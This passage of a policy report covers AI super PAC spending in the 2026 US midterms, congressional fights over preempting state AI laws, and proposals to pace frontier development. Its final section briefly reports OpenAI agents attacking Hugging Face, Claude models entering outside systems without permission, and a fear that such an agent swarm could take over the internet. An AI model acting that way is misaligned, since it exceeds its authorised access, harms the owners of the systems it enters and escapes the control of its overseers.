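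These divisions give negotiators potential partners in both parties, but any leader who makes a deal faces Putnam's problem of satisfying supporters at home.

### Two campaign networks

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, tried to influence AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The table combines figures from Scripps News and NDTV Profit with other press reports.

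| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation, with one national approach | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
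| Affiliated super PACs | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, including $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, and an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu attributes the law to Fairshake's campaign.

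A spokesman for Leading the Future said the group wanted a national framework that would create jobs, protect consumers and keep America ahead of China. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, founded Public First in response to the group and runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Carson argued that most of the public agreed with him, citing polls in which more than 80% of adults wanted government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security.

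Both groups of donors have commercial interests. Andreessen and Horowitz have invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. The independent researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest mirrored the rivalry between the two companies.

Neither network is fully transparent. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. Public First also has a nonprofit, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition restricts only Anthropic's own money. If the gift covers other expenses, it may free other donors' money for campaigns.

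The networks said very little about AI in their advertisements. American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. News Times (2026) described an advertisement, paid for by AI interests, that praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. A Republican consultant said that Leading the Future wanted to help candidates win instead of always talking about its own issue. The approach also avoided reminding voters of an industry many of them disliked. Voters who saw these advertisements would have learned nothing from them about where either party stood on AI.

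Leading the Future said it would support both parties, and nationally it did, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it had backed only Republicans in Texas by mid-March. The group also spent much of its money on candidates likely to win anyway. Such spending does little to change who sits in Congress, but it may get the donors a hearing with members who will be there for years.

### The Bores primary

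The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress. Think Big accused him of hypocrisy on immigration over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. He also pointed out that one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future.

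Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries. The cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen funded another super PAC that spent nearly $2 million for Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

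Industry money may have contributed to his defeat, but super PACs supporting him outspent those opposing him by almost two to one, so money alone cannot explain it. The race is also not evidence of sorting between the parties, because both candidates were Democrats.

Leading the Future won, but it also lost support. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. In June, two Democratic operatives had also founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by union members, AI safety researchers and some OpenAI employees.

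After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and suggested that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) shows that the industry still had plenty of money in July, so lack of money was not the reason.

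### The November results

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, ten of whom won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. The difference in success rates mostly reflects which races the networks chose. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a WIRED report that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost.

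One of them was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit says Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the figure at $4.8 million and attributed the spending to Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC.

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate after campaigning against data centres. Bores told Miller and colleagues that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

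Leading the Future claimed successes too. Its spokesman said no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone who wanted a law should build a broad coalition. For the same reason, the network could lose its most visible races and still protect its donors, because they mainly need to stop or weaken bills, which takes fewer allies than passing them.

About six in ten midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). NDTV Profit puts the figure at two-thirds, citing NBC's exit poll.

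It is less clear how many people voted because of AI. Only about a quarter of voters in the AP poll called AI a "crucial" factor. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres either crucial or "a major factor". The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second question covered more subjects and the 56% includes people who gave the weaker answer. The cost of living mattered to far more people, with about nine in ten in the AP poll calling it crucial or major.

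CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In its wider analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran. Campaigning against data centres may have helped some Democrats in close races, but the party would probably have gained seats without it.

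### Did money divide the parties, or follow a division?

Campaign money probably didn't cause the first party differences on AI, because they appeared before the spending began. State legislators were already divided by party over formal regulation and police use in the 2021–22 survey, years before either network existed. Public concern about AI had also moved in opposite directions in the two parties before Leading the Future started. The party gap in OpenAI's reputation did grow in a period that overlapped with the campaign, but that period also overlapped with Trump's return to office.

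Voters' beliefs about the economy could also have divided them without any campaign. Borwein et al. surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. Respondents' beliefs already matched their political preferences and predicted whether they wanted policies to delay job losses or to help workers adapt. Borwein et al. concluded that politicians could easily exploit these differences. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the political preferences came first.

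The networks' advertisements seldom mentioned AI, so they were a poor way to teach voters a party line on it. News about the donors may have taught them more. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million across the election cycle and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. Democratic candidates then attacked technology billionaires in their speeches. Voters could conclude from this that the AI industry sided with Republicans, even though Leading the Future supported members of both parties. If they did, money and party sorting would reinforce each other.

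To separate these effects, researchers would need to survey the same voters before and after the campaign and compare places with different amounts of advertising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the party gap on licences for large training runs grew from 10 points to 18 where the networks advertised heavily, and from 10 to 17 in similar places where they did not. Advertising would then account for about one point of the eight-point increase. The networks chose where to spend, so the places might differ in other ways, which would undermine the comparison. National news reaches both kinds of place, so its effect would need a separate test, such as an experiment that tells only some participants who the donors are.

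Money might also influence politicians without changing voters' minds. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, said in February that Democrats and Republicans were "scared" of another campaign like Fairshake's. If he is right, some legislators will have abandoned bills or never proposed them, and polls and election results would not show it. Researchers could look for this by comparing the bills and votes of similar members, some of whom a network supported or threatened and some of whom it left alone.

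Candidates do not always side with the donors who support them. McAdams was one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries but still called for federal guardrails. The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, but he supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

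## The federal bargain over state AI laws

The donors behind Leading the Future wanted one national approach to AI. Only Congress can fully provide it, because neither a company nor the president can repeal a state law. From May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House repeatedly sought to preempt state AI laws. At first they offered almost nothing in return, but later they offered child-safety laws or federal rules for frontier models. The later offers resembled the hypothetical trade described earlier, in which developers gain a single national rule and safety advocates gain audits. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals.

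### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules to replace them. Republicans chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a minority can block them with a filibuster. Budget bills must deal with the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI and broadband infrastructure would have had to suspend their AI laws.

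Without a deal, the companies would have to keep complying with a growing number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium's opponents would keep those laws if talks failed, so they had no reason to accept a moratorium that gave them nothing in return.

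Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians, whom a 2024 Tennessee law shields from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics thought this condition could cancel the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying Congress should pass federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act before it blocked state ones. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

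Fewer senators objected to preemption itself than the margin suggests. Cruz voted with the majority once his deal had collapsed, and Blackburn had named laws she wanted Congress to pass first. Some Republicans soon tried again. That September, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a House bill that included another temporary moratorium (Congressional Record, 2025).

### Pressure without a new law

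House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in early December 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order offered these states nothing new in return for giving up their laws.

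The order was an attempt to improve the administration's position if Congress did not agree to preemption. If lawsuits and the loss of funds could weaken state laws, Republicans would have less need to make concessions in Congress to get preemption. But Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the effort had stalled.

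A threat can still work without a court ruling. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since legislators had been arguing about the law, and had postponed it, before the executive order. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could override parts of laws like Colorado's original one. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law either.

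On 20 March 2026, the White House published its proposal to Congress, which asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, welcomed the framework's urgency, while EPIC called it "light on protection". If Congress did nothing, the administration could keep suing, but states could keep legislating, so delay strengthened the states' side. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quoted Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, as saying in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption".

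### The child-safety offer

In June the White House made a more generous offer. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, relayed a report that the administration was discussing a deal with senators. States would be unable to regulate AI for three years, and in return Congress would pass two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, along with federal rules on age verification. The first act would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, and the second would give people rights over AI copies of their voices and appearance. Blackburn led the drafting.

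This was a trade across issues, and it closely matched what Blackburn had asked for a year earlier. If it failed, she could still pursue the online safety bill alone, as she had in 2024, when the Senate passed it 91–3 but the House did not vote on it.

However, while parents' groups and musicians would have gained from the offer, people who wanted states to regulate frontier models would have lost that option without getting requirements for audits or incident reports in return. The offer also drew new opposition from free speech groups. A trade across issues works best when the people who give something up also gain from it, or when the winners can outvote everyone else. Reaching 60 votes in the Senate would have required support from Democrats, many of whom wanted to keep the state laws.

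### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered safety rules in exchange for preemption. Their Great American AI Act, a draft released for comment on 4 June 2026, would impose its main duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies it would cover.

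Each of these companies would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines much as California's law does. It would also have to hire a licensed auditor (an "independent verification organisation" in the draft) to inspect it every six months. The auditor would check whether the company was obeying the law and whether its precautions reduced the risk to an acceptable level. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), auditors would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to federal and state attorneys general. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, would have to report critical safety incidents to the Center. The draft would also protect employees and contractors who reported violations, and would allow fines of up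 to $1 million per violation per day.

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft defined development as whatever a developer did before deployment. Savings clauses kept in force state rules on how people use AI and general state laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. California would have lost a law requiring developers to summarise their training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no difference in the text between federalizing these laws and preempting them.

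The federal transparency and audit duties and the preemption would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan told Hendrix that this would force Congress to check whether the law was working. She said she would accept preemption "only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard", and considered preemption without a meaningful standard just another moratorium.

Without a deal, Obernolte could fall back on the executive order and whatever Republicans could pass while they still controlled Congress, and Democrats could keep the state laws and hope to win the House in November. The White House could veto any deal. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and days earlier Trump had ordered a voluntary system of federal reviews.

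### Why critics rejected the draft

The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, opposed preemption on any terms. Its president, Liz Shuler, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but called "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

Other critics said the draft offered too little in return for preempting state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration,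 since the draft required outside audits and Californian law does not. The savings clauses were also supposed to protect most of the laws she named. But a company sued under one of those laws could argue that the law regulated AI development and was therefore preempted, and nobody could be sure how courts would rule.

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that Congress would deliver the federal half of the bargain. He told Gizmodo that the draft relied on testing and oversight frameworks that "do not yet exist" and that a divided Congress would probably never pass. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said states had stepped in for two decades while Congress failed to act. He called preemption a "generational mistake" because federal law would limit how strict state laws could be, instead of setting a minimum they could exceed.

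The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said within hours that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led a bipartisan task force with Obernolte, and the draft included two of Lieu's bills. Sponsors often add members' bills to a package to win their votes, but including Lieu's did not make up for the draft's preemption provision, which had upset many Democrats.

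Trahan was also under pressure in Massachusetts, where ARI had begun advertising against preemption days before the draft appeared. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* reports polls by the Tech Oversight Project in which 63% of Trahan's constituents and 56% of Obernolte's opposed efforts to "weaken" their states' AI laws on catastrophic risk. The pollster opposed the bill, and the word "weaken" invites opposition, but both sponsors could still expect their opponents to use the figures.

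### What the industry wanted

Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The industry mainly argued that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because companies would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

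Schruers gave a more concrete example at a Washington conference on 1 December. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The question for him was whether the country had a harmonised approach.

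If so, the industry's position is that federal law should preempt state laws, but its underlying interest is in uniform rules. Strict rules would serve that interest as well as weak ones, provided they were the same everywhere. Butler, who sat on the same panel, suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in national law. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle direct conflicts. A bargain like this might give companies most of the uniformity they want and advocates most of the protection they want.

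But companies also want rules that are cheap to follow. Schruers had warned in March against "an overly restrictive approach", and CCIA had asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Companies' response to an offer of strict but uniform rules would show whether they cared more about uniformity or low compliance costs. The White House had ruled out such an offer by asking for a minimal burden.

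### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into several bills so that it would not have to pass through as many as eight committees at once. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The table compares its terms with those of the June draft, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

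| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Strictest duties | No separate tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending |
| Audits | Every six months | Every year, plus continuous outside assessment for the strictest tier |
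| Incident reports go to | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years unless renewed | No expiry date |

A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in California and New York. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending without waiting for Congress.

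The bill also allowed the commerce secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. This would give advocates a way to stop a dangerous model while protecting companies from an arbitrary or endless ban.

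The sponsors had answered some of the criticism. Preemption now covered three subjects instead of everything a developer did before deployment, so California's law on training data would probably have survived. The savings clauses also named laws protecting minors. But the word "new" was open to interpretation. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, said the bill would take precedence over new state laws, whereas Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at statutes including SB 53, which was already in force in California.

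In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the improvements but said states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. He also objected that preemption now had no expiry date and that the bill left too much to developers. ARI itself complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. Outside assessors would consider whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but the company would make the first decision to release it.

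Some of the bill's supporters shared the concern about timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until "their federal replacements are ready", according to Capitol Releases.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had just become public, which gave the sponsors another argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, compared the situation to a "four-alarm fire" and defended an imperfect bill because it could become law (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He saw the alternative as having no federal rules while models became more dangerous.

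In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, also quoted Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he was right, the two sides were closer to agreement on the federal duties than on what should happen to state laws.

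### The Senate talks

Senators, mainly Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were meanwhile negotiating a different bill. They discussed giving AI developers a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The proposal would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

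The negotiators also considered letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models, while allowing companies to challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) also describes a draft that combined these powers with preemption. On paper, this offered advocates more than California's law, which doesn't let the state block a release.

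Two obstacles appeared within days. On 9 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, attributed the trouble to differences over how far the bill should go. On 14 September, Trump said the government already had adequate tools, which suggested that he would not sign new rules, so companies could expect a veto even if the talks succeeded. Republican senators had less reason to make concessions for a bill that their own president might reject. Democrats also had a reason to wait before accepting preemption, because the coming election might improve their bargaining position.

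The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

### The election and the rewrite

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which gave them more reason to wait. From January they would control committees and could investigate AI companies without passing a law. Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, had already proposed enforceable standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Democrats also gained governorships and took full control of six more states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Without a federal deal, companies could now expect stricter state laws. National Law Review wrote that preemption by Congress had become "far less likely".

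On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with a floor, so more protective state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

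The floor addressed the complaints of Carson, Steinhauser and many Democrats, but removed most of what companies wanted. A developer would face the federal audits and still have to follow any stricter state law. This is close to the audit duty alone in the earlier invented example, which left developers worse off than no deal. Even companies willing to accept audits would have little reason to help pass the bill, unless they feared that Congress would later pass something harsher.

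A floor would also leave some legal uncertainty. A state might require faster incident reports but less thorough audits than the federal law, and someone would have to decide whether the "more protective" test applied to the state's law as a whole or to each duty separately.

Trahan's party could stop preemption alone, but it needed Republicans for almost everything else, including passing the bill. With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump could veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, that would mean 11 Republican senators and, with the 259 House seats that Democrats had secured, 31 Republican representatives.

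One way around the veto is to attach a measure to a bill that the president badly wants. The annual defence bill was the obvious candidate in December 2026, as it had been a year before, but this time lawmakers in both parties mainly wanted to add limits on sales of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved one such bill by 42–2. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* described Trahan's outline as a separate proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also identified chip exports as the subject on which Congress might act before January.

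### Interests, distrust or principle

Only some of the resistance to preemption is a matter of principle. The AFL-CIO rejected any preemption, and some defenders of states' rights dislike it whatever Congress offers. Others set conditions for accepting it, so they are bargaining over terms even if they use the language of principle. Steinhauser, Butler and Trahan all described federal standards they could accept. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

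There is better evidence of distrust of federal promises. Carson and AVERI disagreed about the bill's merits, but both noticed that states would give up their powers before federal audits began. This is the same commitment problem as in the earlier audit example. Suppose a three-year ceiling took effect at once and auditors needed two years to get licensed and start work. States would lose three years of authority in exchange for one year of audits. Without an expiry date, companies could keep the ceiling even if the audits never worked. Congress could address this by delaying preemption until licensed auditors had completed their first inspections.

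Conflicting interests still explain more of the outcome. The 2025 moratorium failed before anyone had offered safety rules in return, so distrust of federal audits cannot have been the cause. In 2026 the White House wanted a lighter standard than most advocates would accept in exchange for state laws, and a president who would not sign strict rules could block even a well-designed trade. Each side's alternatives to a deal also mattered. Republicans tried to get preemption through a budget bill and an executive order before they offered audits. By the time they did, Democrats had reason to expect better terms after the election, and after they won it, Trahan withdrew the ceiling.

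Mutual dislike seems to have mattered less. Members of both parties wrote the draft and sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and in November others started a bipartisan caucus on AI safety. Offering critics a delayed ceiling on state laws would help separate the remaining explanations. If they accepted it with the federal duties unchanged, their main objection was that Congress might not keep its promises. If they asked for tougher duties first, the dispute was over how strict those duties should be. If they refused any ceiling, however strict the federal rules, they objected in principle to limiting state laws.

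## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

A developer can slow down without waiting for Congress, but its rivals may carry on, win its customers and build the next generation of models first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each follow their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

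### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In this table of invented payoffs, the first figure in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 6 from slowing and 8 from racing. If B races, A gets nothing from slowing and 2 from racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing. Promising each other to slow down would not help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

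Now suppose the two developers sign an agreement with inspections and a fine. If one races while the other slows, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching the one that races, which must then pay a fine of 6. The expected fine is 3, so the payoff from racing alone falls from 8 to 5. If both race, the agreement lapses and neither pays.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
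| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A does best by slowing if B slows and by racing if B races, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should slow only if it thinks the chance that B will slow is above two-thirds.

As with a conditional commitment, the fine deters cheating only if detection is likely. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, racing alone would be worth 7.4, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Fast detection also reduces the need for trust. If A could quickly find out that B was racing and catch up, slowing alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. Slowing would then be A's better choice as long as B was more likely than not to slow.

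Evidence of danger can have the same effect as a fine. Suppose both developers come to believe that if either one races, the risk of an accident lowers both their payoffs by 3 on average. Racing alone is again worth 5, less than the 6 from slowing together. But if B races, A gets −1 from racing and −3 from slowing, so A still has no reason to slow down first.

### From a pause pledge to "pacing"

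Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if other developers did not pause. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

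Nathan Calvin of Encode later cited this change and Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power among his reasons to doubt the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi described Amodei's reply, which listed costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger, who wants much stronger restrictions, agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a good deal.

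In June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let countries pause AI development together. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate one. The letter says society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

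Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that more than 1,290 people had signed the letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The leading companies had not accepted the six-month pause demanded in 2023, but endorsing this request did not commit them to anything. The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing alone.

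The attack on Hugging Face that summer involved OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic also disclosed several cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems without permission. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic also paused some of its work. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, which is the information A needs about B in the assurance game.

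In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

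His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with the plan and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the plan.

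Supporters did not all want the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were still being tested inside OpenAI. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and Trump rejected one too, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

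### The White House Accord

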